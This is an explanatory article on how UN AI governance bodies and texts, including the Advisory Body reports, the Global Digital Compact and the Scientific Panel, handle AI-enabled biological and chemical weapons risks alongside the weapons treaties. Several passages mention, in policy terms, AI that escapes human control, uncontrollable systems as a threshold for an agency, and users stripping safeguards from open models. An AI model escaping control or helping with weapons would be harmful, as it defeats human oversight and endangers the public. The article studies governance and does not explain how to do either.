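# Weapons of Mass Destruction in the UN's AI Advisory Body, Pact for the Future and Scientific Panel on AI

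## The UN bodies and weapons treaties involved

The United Nations (UN) uses the term weapons of mass destruction for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. It has worked to limit them since the 1940s through treaties, committees and a dedicated department. Its current effort to govern artificial intelligence (AI) began in October 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of expert advisers. By July 2026 the UN had an expert report, a declaration by world leaders, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, all dealing at least in part with AI. The two efforts overlap where AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and it is not obvious which side of the UN is responsible for that risk.

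The problem arises because the AI systems in question are civilian products, built by companies and universities for ordinary purposes. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, answer questions on almost any subject, including science, and can carry out long tasks for a user. Researchers train narrower biological design tools on data about genes and proteins and use them to propose new molecules, for instance for medicines. Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher could also help someone who wants to do harm. In 2026 the UN's scientific panel took up the empirical question of how much practical help such a person would get. UN officials have raised the risk without waiting for a settled answer. In November 2026 Khotcholava (2026) counted AI-enabled risks among today's biological threats in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article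 for the UN's disarmament research institute. On 7 December Guterres told diplomats in Geneva that AI could dramatically increase the threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

### The AI texts and their legal weight

| Date | Text or event | Who made it | What kind of thing it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Advisory Body starts work | The Secretary-General | Source of expert advice | No one |
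| December 2023 | Interim report | Advisory Body | Expert advice | No one |
| 19 September 2024 | Final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* | Advisory Body | Expert advice | No one |
| 22 September 2024 | Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex (resolution 79/1) | General Assembly | Political commitment | No State in law |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | General Assembly | Mandate | The UN's own staff and the two new bodies |
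| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report | Scientific Panel | Expert advice under a mandate | No one |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Governments and other participants | Discussion under a mandate | No one |

None of these texts is a treaty, which would bind the States that joined it. A General Assembly resolution, whatever its wording, is a recommendation to the 193 UN members, each of which has one vote in the Assembly. The Assembly has more power within the UN, where it can create a body, set its tasks and instruct the Secretary-General to support it. Resolution 79/325 is a mandate to the UN in this sense, but governments are free to ignore the results.

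The High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) had even less authority. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominees, and lasted 12 months. Some members came from governments and others from companies or civil society, but all served in a personal capacity, so no State had to endorse what they wrote. They wrote the interim report in less than two months and the final one in less than three, and spent another five months on consultation.

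The United Nations' press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) lists the seven recommendations in the Advisory Body's final report: an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training and computing resources, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The Advisory Body based much of its case on how many countries existing arrangements left out. Only seven of the UN's 193 members belonged to all seven of the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined, and 118 belonged to none.

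Two of those recommendations, the panel and the dialogue, were already in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments adopted three days after the report came out. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a declaration of 56 actions on matters from poverty to outer space. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reported that world leaders adopted the package by consensus, despite a last-minute amendment from a group that included Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Consensus gives the Pact some political weight but does not make it law. The official edition, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), introduces the leaders' commitments with "We decide to", but a government that fails to act on them faces no legal consequence.

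In the Compact, governments agreed to create a panel and a dialogue. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set out how they would work eleven months later. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which means they may set out what the research shows about a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a meeting of up to two days a year at which governments and other participants hear and discuss that report. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then write a summary. A sentence in the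 preamble, the non-military clause, confines both bodies to non-military AI.

Neither body is well funded or permanent. The Secretariat has to support them within existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. The Assembly can decide on their future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These consultations are the closest the arrangement comes to a negotiation, and their results will feed into the review.

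The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but it voted on the appointment of the experts. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, so more than 70 members abstained or did not vote. The experts' terms run from February 2026 to February 2029. Five months into those terms, the Scientific Panel published its preliminary report, and the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. The preliminary report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and security is part of one of them. It has the same legal standing as the Advisory Body's report, but governments asked for this one and have a fixed date each year to discuss it.

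### The two conventions

On the disarmament side, the central texts are binding treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Until then, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but left States free to make and store them. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the newer treaty's parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and never to help anyone else obtain them. They must also take any measures necessary to prevent such activity on their own territory. The text does not expressly ban use, but the parties have since agreed at a review conference that the ban covers it, because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. The treaty has 189 parties, according to Prior (2026)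 in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Under the text published by India's national authority, NACWC, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. Parties also may not help or encourage anyone else to break the ban.

The two treaties differ most in enforcement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a separate international organisation in The Hague whose inspectors verify the destruction of old stocks and visit chemical plants. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student handbook, the OPCW also carries out challenge inspections, which one party can request against another, and investigates alleged use of chemical weapons. It relies on designated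 laboratories to analyse samples independently, and these must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their status.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable system for checking compliance. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request. The Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but this is little help when a country is developing weapons it has not yet used.

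Timing is part of the explanation. Diplomats wrote the biological treaty during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and Western governments preferred a ban without verification to no ban. The chemical treaty came two decades later, when Moscow had dropped its objection and chemical companies were willing to help design inspections they could accept. Biology is also harder to inspect. A chemical arsenal requires large amounts of raw material from industrial plants, which governments can declare and inspectors can measure. Living agents multiply, so an inventory proves little, and the equipment in a suspect laboratory may look just like the equipment in a vaccine plant.

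Governments tried to fix this by negotiating a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The current attempt is a working group of the parties, which Guterres addressed on 7 December. Its seventh session closed in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). By the end of August 2026 it had five negotiating days left, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics, and scientific and technological change is another. In August delegates made progress on a standing mechanism to review new science, but controls on transfers of materials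 and technology remained deeply contested. Even if the group finishes, it can only send recommendations to the treaty's review conference in 2027, so inspections are still a long way off.

### The general-purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention define what they ban by its intended purpose rather than by a list of forbidden substances. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

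Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose the treaty allows, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Chlorine, for example, is legal when waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water or when factories use it in large quantities. It is a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, or stores it for that purpose. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* makes clear that chlorine is on none of the Convention's three schedules, the lists of chemicals that guide verification, but the ban still applies to it.

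The treaty text, which the OPCW also publishes, names the allowed purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on the toxicity of a chemical as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The type and amount of a chemical must also fit its holder's stated purpose, so a water company would have to explain why it held a hundred years' supply of chlorine. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes.

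The drafters chose this approach to cover toxic chemicals that did not exist yet, according to The Trench, a specialist site on chemical and biological disarmament. Both treaties apply to an agent whatever its origin or method of production, so toxins and pathogens designed with the help of AI fall under the existing bans without any amendment. The AI model itself, however, is neither an agent nor a munition, and the definitions in the two treaties do not mention software.

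The criterion is also difficult to apply because testing a sample cannot show what its owner intends to do with it. Inspectors can check whether a company's stocks match its declared business, but they have much less evidence for judging a researcher with a small amount of material and a plausible project. It is similarly difficult to tell a legitimate scientific question to a chatbot from a malicious one.

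### Resolution 1540 and non-State actors

Treaties bind the governments that join them, but not the terrorist groups and lone individuals whom many people worry about in connection with AI. The Security Council addressed this gap in 2004 with resolution 1540. It adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council, unlike the General Assembly, to impose duties on every UN member. States that never joined either convention must therefore comply too.

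The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* sets out the duties of States. A State may not support any non-State actor who tries to develop, acquire, make, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-State actors from doing, attempting, assisting or financing any of these things. It must also control related materials at home by accounting for them, guarding them, policing its borders and regulating exports. The resolution defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This definition doesn't require a link to terrorism, and it can cover one person working alone on a computer.

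Enforcement is weak. A committee of the Council's 15 members monitors what States do, with help from up to nine experts, but it does not investigate or prosecute violations. Its mandate runs until November 2032. The committee does not prescribe a list of goods to control, so each government decides which materials and technologies to control. By January 2023, 185 States had sent the committee a first report, and 124 of them had added further information. An entry in the committee's table of national measures shows that a State has taken a step, but not necessarily that it has fully met the obligation.

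### Who handles disarmament inside the UN

The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is the part of the Secretariat that supports these bodies and treaties. It has no power over States. For resolution 1540, it helps governments draft national plans, trains officials, employs regional coordinators in Africa and Asia, and involves industry and civil society, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Much of the money comes from voluntary contributions by a handful of governments, the European Union and the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation. The Office also houses the Biological Weapons Convention's small Implementation Support Unit, the closest thing the treaty has to a permanent staff. Among other tasks, the unit supports meetings, handles paperwork and keeps an up-to-date record of what the parties have agreed about the treaty's meaning, but it does not carry out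 inspections.

Governments debate disarmament in the First Committee of the General Assembly, one of six main committees in which every UN member sits. The United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)* describes its remit as all disarmament and international security matters within the scope of the UN Charter. The Assembly's first resolution, adopted in January 1946 on this committee's recommendation, concerned atomic energy. Each yearly session moves from a general debate to discussions by theme and then to action on draft texts. The full Assembly then adopts what the committee recommends, and the results are again recommendations to States. According to EUNPDC's *Central components of the UN Disarmament Machinery*, a course from a European network of research institutes, the committee produces roughly 50 resolutions and decisions a year, in seven clusters. One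 cluster covers nuclear weapons and another covers "other weapons of mass destruction", which include biological and chemical weapons. The committee can also set up groups of government experts to study particular problems.

The First Committee has addressed AI as a military subject. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* records that, on the committee's recommendation, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, its first on AI in the military domain. Resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue eight months later, went to the full Assembly without reference to the First Committee or any other main committee.

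## What the Advisory Body said about biological and chemical risks

The UN AI Advisory Body warned only once that AI could help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, writing in its *Interim Report* (2023) that AI models "could lower the barriers for access to weapons of mass destruction". It removed that sentence from its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), published nine months later. It did not write anywhere in the final report's hundred or so pages that AI could help anyone make a biological or chemical weapon.

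The Advisory Body's risk chapter, about six pages long, does cover other dangers. It starts with bias, surveillance, false answers from chatbots, disinformation and AI's energy use, then turns to an expert survey, a page on security and a table of risks. A footnote describes the list of risks as illustrative and incomplete, so a danger's absence doesn't prove that the members thought it small.

### Box 3: autonomous weapons and military AI

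The main passage on security is Box 3. It opens by observing that many AI technologies are easy to repurpose, but then discusses policing, border control and the battlefield rather than biology. Among the dangers of military AI, the Advisory Body listed new arms races, a lower threshold for conflict, the spread of the technology to non-State actors and erosion of the laws of war. The members wrote that machines should not make decisions to kill and that governments should draw clear red lines, including one against AI that selects and attacks targets on its own. They counted 120 States that already supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, and urged governments to finish negotiating it by 2026, as the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked.

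Two requests near the end of the box are more relevant to terrorists using chatbots. The members wanted States to set up controls throughout the life cycle of AI systems to keep criminal and terrorist groups from acquiring powerful and possibly autonomous ones. The only control they specified was proper decommissioning of military AI. They also wanted industry to consider ways to prevent misuse of AI "for malicious or unintended military purposes".

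The wording of both requests fits the problem of a dangerous machine falling into the wrong hands, though they could be read broadly to cover biological misuse, since an AI system's life cycle includes its public release. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen would not need to steal a military system, because they could use an ordinary chatbot or download a published model. The relevant controls would then be the developer's testing, the model's refusals and monitoring for suspicious use. The members did call for common approaches to testing, but only for AI in the security and military domain. They did not mention States' existing duties under Security Council resolution 1540.

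### Box 4: a single phrase

Box 4 sorts AI risks under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. One entry under individuals covers physical and mental integrity, health, safety and security. Its examples include nudging (design that steers people's choices), loneliness, lethal autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, and the last is "interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems". Biological and chemical dangers appear nowhere else in the risk chapter.

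The Advisory Body did not explain the phrase. "Interaction" suggests that AI is connected to something that already exists, such as a nuclear plant or a network of sensors that detects toxic gas. The interim version of the list supports this reading because it used "defence" instead of "systems", and defence in this context usually means protecting people against chemical or biological agents. "Systems" is broader and could include weapons, but a person who asks an AI model how to make a weapon is not obviously interacting with a chemical or biological system.

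The phrase is also oddly placed under individuals. A contagious agent could kill people in many countries, and the members put terrorism and organised crime under a separate entry for international and national security.

Outside the risk chapter, the Advisory Body presented biology mostly as an opportunity. In Box 1, the members praised AI that had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Over two million scientists in more than 190 countries had used the resulting open database, and developers had since extended the method to DNA, RNA and other molecules. The members added that AI was speeding up the discovery of new chemical compounds. These tools are closely related to the biological design tools that prompt much of the worry about misuse, but the box's only caution about harmful use is a passing remark that some of this research should be done responsibly.

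The final report treats the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention as existing law. The members used them as models for a possible AI agency, and a footnote lists them among the international rules on which governments could base a policy dialogue. That footnote contains the report's only remaining use of the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". A chart of UN instruments relevant to AI also includes both treaties, but mistakenly marks only the biological one as binding. The report's total of 23 binding instruments repeats the mistake.

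### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The Advisory Body arranged Box 4 by potential victims instead of writing a conventional list of dangers. The members wrote that a complete list for all time would be "a fool's errand" because AI and its uses change so quickly. They preferred to ask who is at risk and where, and who should be accountable in each case. A heading such as "risk to safety" gives a government little to act on. If officials know that a hiring system disadvantages a particular group, they know whom to protect and which company to question.

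The members used children as an example of the method. They started from what children need and arrived at measures a ministry could adopt, such as impact assessments for AI systems, age-appropriate design and strict protection of children's data.

Another reason was that most countries had no part in the main AI initiatives outside the UN. The members thought that, as a result, those initiatives neglected topics such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. If the same few countries kept defining the risks, policy could miss the concerns of people who would live with the consequences.

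These are good reasons for asking who is vulnerable, but the question is much less useful for a rare event that could kill very many people. Suppose, for illustration, that AI added a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a deliberate epidemic that killed ten million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 10,000,000), although in almost every year nobody would die. To decide how much effort this risk deserves, a government needs estimates of the probability and the death toll, and some idea of which measures would reduce them. Knowing that nearly everyone is vulnerable does not help it rank the risk against others or identify who could prevent the attack.

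The question does help with preparing for an outbreak. An epidemic would probably do the most damage where hospitals and laboratories are weakest, so donors could send help there in advance. This would limit the harm from an attack but do little to prevent one.

The interim report used a broader method than the final report. It considered the technical flaws of AI first, then inappropriate use (including dual use, where the same technology has peaceful and harmful applications), then relations between people and machines, and finally vulnerability. The final report organises its list by vulnerability alone. The Advisory Body's members had also promised to develop their first list into a framework for assessing risks. The final report still has only a list, and a "global governance risk taxonomy" is among the first-year tasks of the AI office it recommends.

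The members' focus on the near term had the same effect. During their consultations they met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others who feared extinction. They did not claim to know who was right, and chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact". This approach gives less weight to any danger for which the most convincing evidence would be a disaster. The members acknowledged the problem later in the report, warning that if the world waited for a threat from AI to emerge, any response might come too late.

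### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The Advisory Body commissioned a survey of experts' concerns about AI risks, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied. The organisers invited people from among their own contacts and the Body's, then added people whom early respondents recommended. The respondents were well balanced by gender and region, although half came from the UN's group of Western countries and 72 were from the United States. Because the sample was not random, the percentages may not hold for AI experts in general.

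Respondents rated how concerned they were that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They did this for 14 areas of harm, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The six results that the Body highlighted were these:

| Area of harm | Organisers' examples | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | Disinformation, impersonation | 78% |
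| Use of AI in armed conflict by State actors | Autonomous weapons | 75% |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | Concentration of wealth and power | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-State actors | Crime, terrorism | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | Biased hiring or criminal justice | 67% |
| Use by State actors that harms individuals | Mass surveillance | 65% |

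None of the 14 areas named biological or chemical weapons. Respondents could have expressed concern about malicious use by non-State actors because they feared that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen, or because they were thinking of fraud or blackmail, and the 72% includes both. The question about armed conflict gave autonomous weapons as its example and would not cover a government that secretly developed a biological weapon in peacetime. The survey therefore cannot show how experts ranked biological or chemical misuse against other risks.

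The 18-month limit would have made such a ranking difficult even with a better list. In the invented example of the epidemic, the chance of an attack within 18 months would be about 0.15%. An expert who believed that could reasonably choose "not concerned", because the attack would almost certainly not happen in that period, yet the expected toll would be 15,000 deaths. A question about harm that is likely to grow soon will favour common and visible problems.

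The organisers based the questionnaire's 14 areas on the list in Box 4 but left out the phrase about chemical and biological systems. They did include two more speculative dangers: AI systems that act on their own in unintended ways, perhaps beyond human control, and AI systems that interact badly with each other. These were the only areas where fewer than half the respondents were concerned or very concerned. Since the organisers included loss of control, they could also have added a line on weapons of mass destruction.

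The survey had several open questions, so some respondents may have raised the subject in their own words, but the Body published little of what they wrote. It published a chart of the people respondents thought AI might harm, but no similar chart for types of harm. Of 188 usable answers about who might be harmed, 46 mentioned the global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities. The published categories of expertise also do not identify specialists in biology or weapons, so nobody can separate their answers from the rest.

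The detailed results also show that worry about malicious use by non-State actors was widespread among the experts surveyed. Respondents from the Western group gave it an average score of 4.00, and everyone else gave it 4.05. Men scored it 4.01 and women 4.06, the smallest difference between the sexes in any of the 14 areas. These scores weaken one possible defence of the Body's brief treatment of terrorism, that it is mainly a Western concern.

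### The consultations on peace and security

The Advisory Body also held "deep dives", expert sessions on particular subjects, with more than 500 participants in all. Three were on peace and security, held on 12 April, 29 April and 20 May 2024, and no other subject had more than two. The last of these three took place a week after the survey opened, too late to influence its questions.

The published record of these three sessions contains only their titles and dates. The Body summarised its sessions on children and on the social effects of AI in separate boxes, but it did not attribute anything in Box 3 to the security sessions. Readers cannot tell whether any specialist in biological or chemical weapons attended, or whether the subject came up.

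The Body's own questions may have steered the discussion away from weapons of mass destruction. Its members had warned about these weapons in the interim report, but they did not ask about them a few pages later, when they ended the report with a list of points on which they wanted comments. The list included how risk assessments should relate to specific uses of AI, "notably autonomous weapons systems", and when to draw red lines, which they compared to the ban on human cloning.

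### From the interim report to the final one

The warning about weapons of mass destruction was the largest of several changes between the two versions.

| Subject | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Help in obtaining weapons of mass destruction | AI models could lower the barriers to access | No equivalent |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters in the list of risks | Interaction with "defence", under life, safety and security | Interaction with "systems", under a broader entry that also covers health and mental integrity |
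| Terrorism and organised crime in the list of risks | Absent | Both present, under international and national security |
| Experience with chemical and biological weapons | Relevant to managing AI risks in general | Mainly a source of models for a possible AI agency |
| Monitoring and emergency response | The world must create these capabilities | The case for an agency with strong powers is not yet made |

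The members did not explain why they removed the warning, but its position in the interim report may help explain the decision. It appeared in a passage on what international institutions should do, after the chapter on risks, alongside cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons, harmful bots and AI that escapes human control. The members cited these dangers to argue for global capabilities to monitor AI, report incidents and respond quickly. An accompanying table mentioned "off-switches" and allowed more than three years to set up an emergency response.

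This argument lost support during the consultations. Commenters told the Advisory Body that governments would need to agree on treaty obligations before anyone could build institutions to monitor and enforce them. The members also found little interest among States in an expensive new organisation. They settled on seven lighter proposals and dropped the passage that contained the warning, most likely because they had dropped the proposal it supported and nobody found another place for it.

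Ignorance is not a plausible explanation, since the members had written the sentence themselves. They included Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer of OpenAI. Disagreement is a possible explanation, since both reports represent a majority consensus and no member had to endorse every point. But the published texts show no sign of a dispute about biological or chemical weapons.

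The final report also does not clearly reaffirm the warning about weapons of mass destruction. In its introduction, the members reaffirmed their interim findings on "opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges". Those are the titles of two chapters in the interim report, and neither chapter contained the sentence about weapons of mass destruction.

### What critics said

Published commentary on the two reports focused more on subjects other than biological and chemical risks. The Malaysian newspaper The Star, in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), listed disinformation, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and criminal use as the dangers the experts had stressed. Tech Policy Press' *Deficits, Gaps and Compromises in the UN's Governing AI for Humanity* described the Body as alert to bias, surveillance, false output, the integrity of information, peace and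 security, and energy use. Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation that had followed the process closely, noted in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that both reports had the same guiding principles.

The criticism most relevant to catastrophic misuse concerned open models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, a response to the Body's request for comments, objected that the interim report was broadly favourable to openness in AI. It recommended that the Body take a more critical view and address the risks more explicitly. Openness matters for biological and chemical misuse because a company can close a suspicious customer's account, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards.

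The Advisory Body's final report includes a two-page box on openness. The members treated openness as a matter of degree and acknowledged that it brings risks as well as benefits. They reproduced a researcher's chart in which fully open models allow the most outside scrutiny and the least control over risk. They also wrote that companies often cite safety as a reason for keeping details secret. But they did not name any catastrophe that secrecy might help to prevent, such as one caused by biological misuse.

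The members wanted the future scientific panel to work out when openness is appropriate, and suggested that governments discuss what limits, if any, should apply to the most advanced open models. They also proposed that the panel publish special reports when new risks appeared. The Scientific Panel that resulted named biological threats among the possible misuses of AI in its first report, according to the Bahraini news site GDN Online.

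## Weapons treaties as models for a future AI agency

The UN AI Advisory Body wrote most about weapons of mass destruction at the end of its final report, where it discussed institutions. As part of their terms of reference, its members considered the possible functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI. Their response is in paragraphs 190 to 210 and in Box 16, which covers earlier institutions over two pages. They did not recommend an agency for the time being, but they outlined one, taking much of the outline from treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

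The members wrote that the world wars led to the modern international system, and that more powerful weapons led to arrangements that limited their spread while promoting peaceful uses of the technology. If the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, they argued, governments might have to consider an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They cited the weapons treaties as evidence that controls can grow in this way.

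### Chemical and biological precedents

For chemistry, the Advisory Body traced the treaties from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, which set rules for warfare, through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It wrote that dual-use chemicals had long been subject to limits on access, protocols for storage and use, and a ban on turning them into weapons.

The Hague and Geneva rules restricted the use of poison gas in war but did little to control who could make or store it. Armies still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, which began 15 years after the first Hague conference of 1899. Limits on production and storage came mainly with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, 94 years after that conference. If similar limits on AI took as long, counting from the Advisory Body's first meetings in 2023, they would arrive in 2117.

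For biology, the members cited the ban on biological weapons and the 1975 limits on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. Molecular biologists meeting that year at Asilomar in California agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and ruled out some experiments for which nobody could guarantee containment. The members also mentioned the continuing restrictions on human cloning as an example of the kind of "red line" that AI research might one day need.

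Asilomar is a useful precedent because the scientists took precautions before anyone had been harmed. But it was not part of the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force the same year. Researchers proposed the limits and national funding agencies turned them into guidelines, which worked partly because most of the laboratories depended on public money. Companies, however, pay for the most capable AI models themselves. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can no longer be contained.

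The members also wanted continued scientific assessment, and gave as examples the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention. The board is a standing group of experts who advise the head of the OPCW on new science. Article XII is much weaker. It required only one conference of the parties, five years after the treaty entered into force, which had to take relevant scientific developments into account. The parties have continued to hold review conferences about every five years, which would be far too slow for AI, and in August 2026 their working group was still negotiating a standing mechanism for reviewing science.

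### The nuclear bargain and its limits

The best-known model for an AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The Advisory Body described the "grand bargain" behind it, in which countries would share the benefits of nuclear energy in power generation, agriculture and medicine in exchange for guarantees that nobody would use it to make more weapons. The Body counted 182 States that had signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, under which the IAEA checks that they are not diverting nuclear material.

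Those checks involve a lot of physical work. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency cannot punish anyone. As Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a case to the Security Council, and only the Council can impose UN sanctions.

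In paragraph 201 the members explained why they thought nuclear energy was a poor comparison for AI. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific, unevenly distributed materials, and States control much of what a nuclear programme needs. "AI" is a vague term for a very wide range of applications, and the most powerful capabilities are spread across industry and States. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, while the members expected AI weapons to be neither.

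Some of these objections are weaker when AI is compared with chemistry. The OPCW inspects privately owned chemical plants, so private ownership does not rule out inspection. Chemicals also have many legitimate uses, and the general-purpose criterion accounts for this by regulating them according to their intended use. The members did not mention the criterion, although it may be the most useful idea in either convention for a technology whose uses nobody can list in advance.

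Cost and concealment are more serious problems. Like AI, biological weapons can be much cheaper and easier to hide than nuclear ones, and their treaty is the one without inspectors. Governments tried to create a verification system for it and failed. The Advisory Body's reasoning implies that AI has more in common with biology than with nuclear energy, though its members did not draw this conclusion.

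They considered several civilian models as well. The international bodies for aviation and shipping deal with technologies whose civilian and military uses are easy to tell apart, which is not true of general-purpose AI. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money and talent, but AI research needs a more distributed approach. Box 16 has four lessons from such institutions:

- Governments need a shared scientific understanding before they can agree on policy, as with the UN's climate panel.
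- Industry and governments can write strong standards together, as they do in civil aviation and in the fight against money laundering.
- Severe risks need global monitoring, such as the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board provide.
- Countries need access to the resources and benefits of research, which CERN and the IAEA offer.

The six institutions in the box do not include the OPCW or the Biological Weapons Convention. A group of experts convened by Microsoft focused on the same six.

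The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, may be the most promising model in Box 16 for addressing biological and chemical misuse. It has no treaty, but its members review one another's laws and practice, and a bad review damages a country's reputation. Governments could review one another's supervision of AI developers in the same way, which would be a stronger check than the reports States write about themselves under Security Council resolution 1540.

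### Six functions and three thresholds

In paragraph 209, the Advisory Body listed six functions an AI agency might have and named the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the IAEA among the institutions whose experience the agency could draw on. The OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention offer very different amounts of experience.

| Possible function of an AI agency | Nearest equivalent for chemical weapons | Nearest equivalent for biological weapons |
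|---|---|---|
| Develop and spread standards and norms for AI safety | Treaty rules and OPCW guidance | Understandings reached at review conferences |
| Monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law | National declarations and routine inspections | Annual reports by the parties about their own laboratories and disease outbreaks |
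| Receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, and report serious breaches | OPCW investigations and challenge inspections | Complaints to the Security Council; investigations of alleged use by the Secretary-General |
| Verify compliance with international obligations | OPCW inspectors | None |
| Coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after AI safety incidents | Help for States under attack; suspension of a party's rights | A promise by the parties to help a victim, with no standing response body |
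| Promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI | OPCW training and support for chemists | A duty to cooperate, with no agency to organise it |

The members called all of these institutions "relevant agencies", but the Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty with a support unit. Wasil and colleagues put the unit's full-time staff at three.

Paragraph 207 is about when governments might begin a formal process to create an agency. The members suggested three possible thresholds:

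- the prospect of someone developing AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or State;
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the AI systems of the time.

The list of thresholds does not include help with making biological or chemical weapons, and such help would not normally meet any of the three. If a commercial chatbot gave a terrorist decisive help with a pathogen, the resulting epidemic could kill millions of people. But the company could still switch the chatbot off, everyone would know who had built it, and it might be well short of superintelligence.

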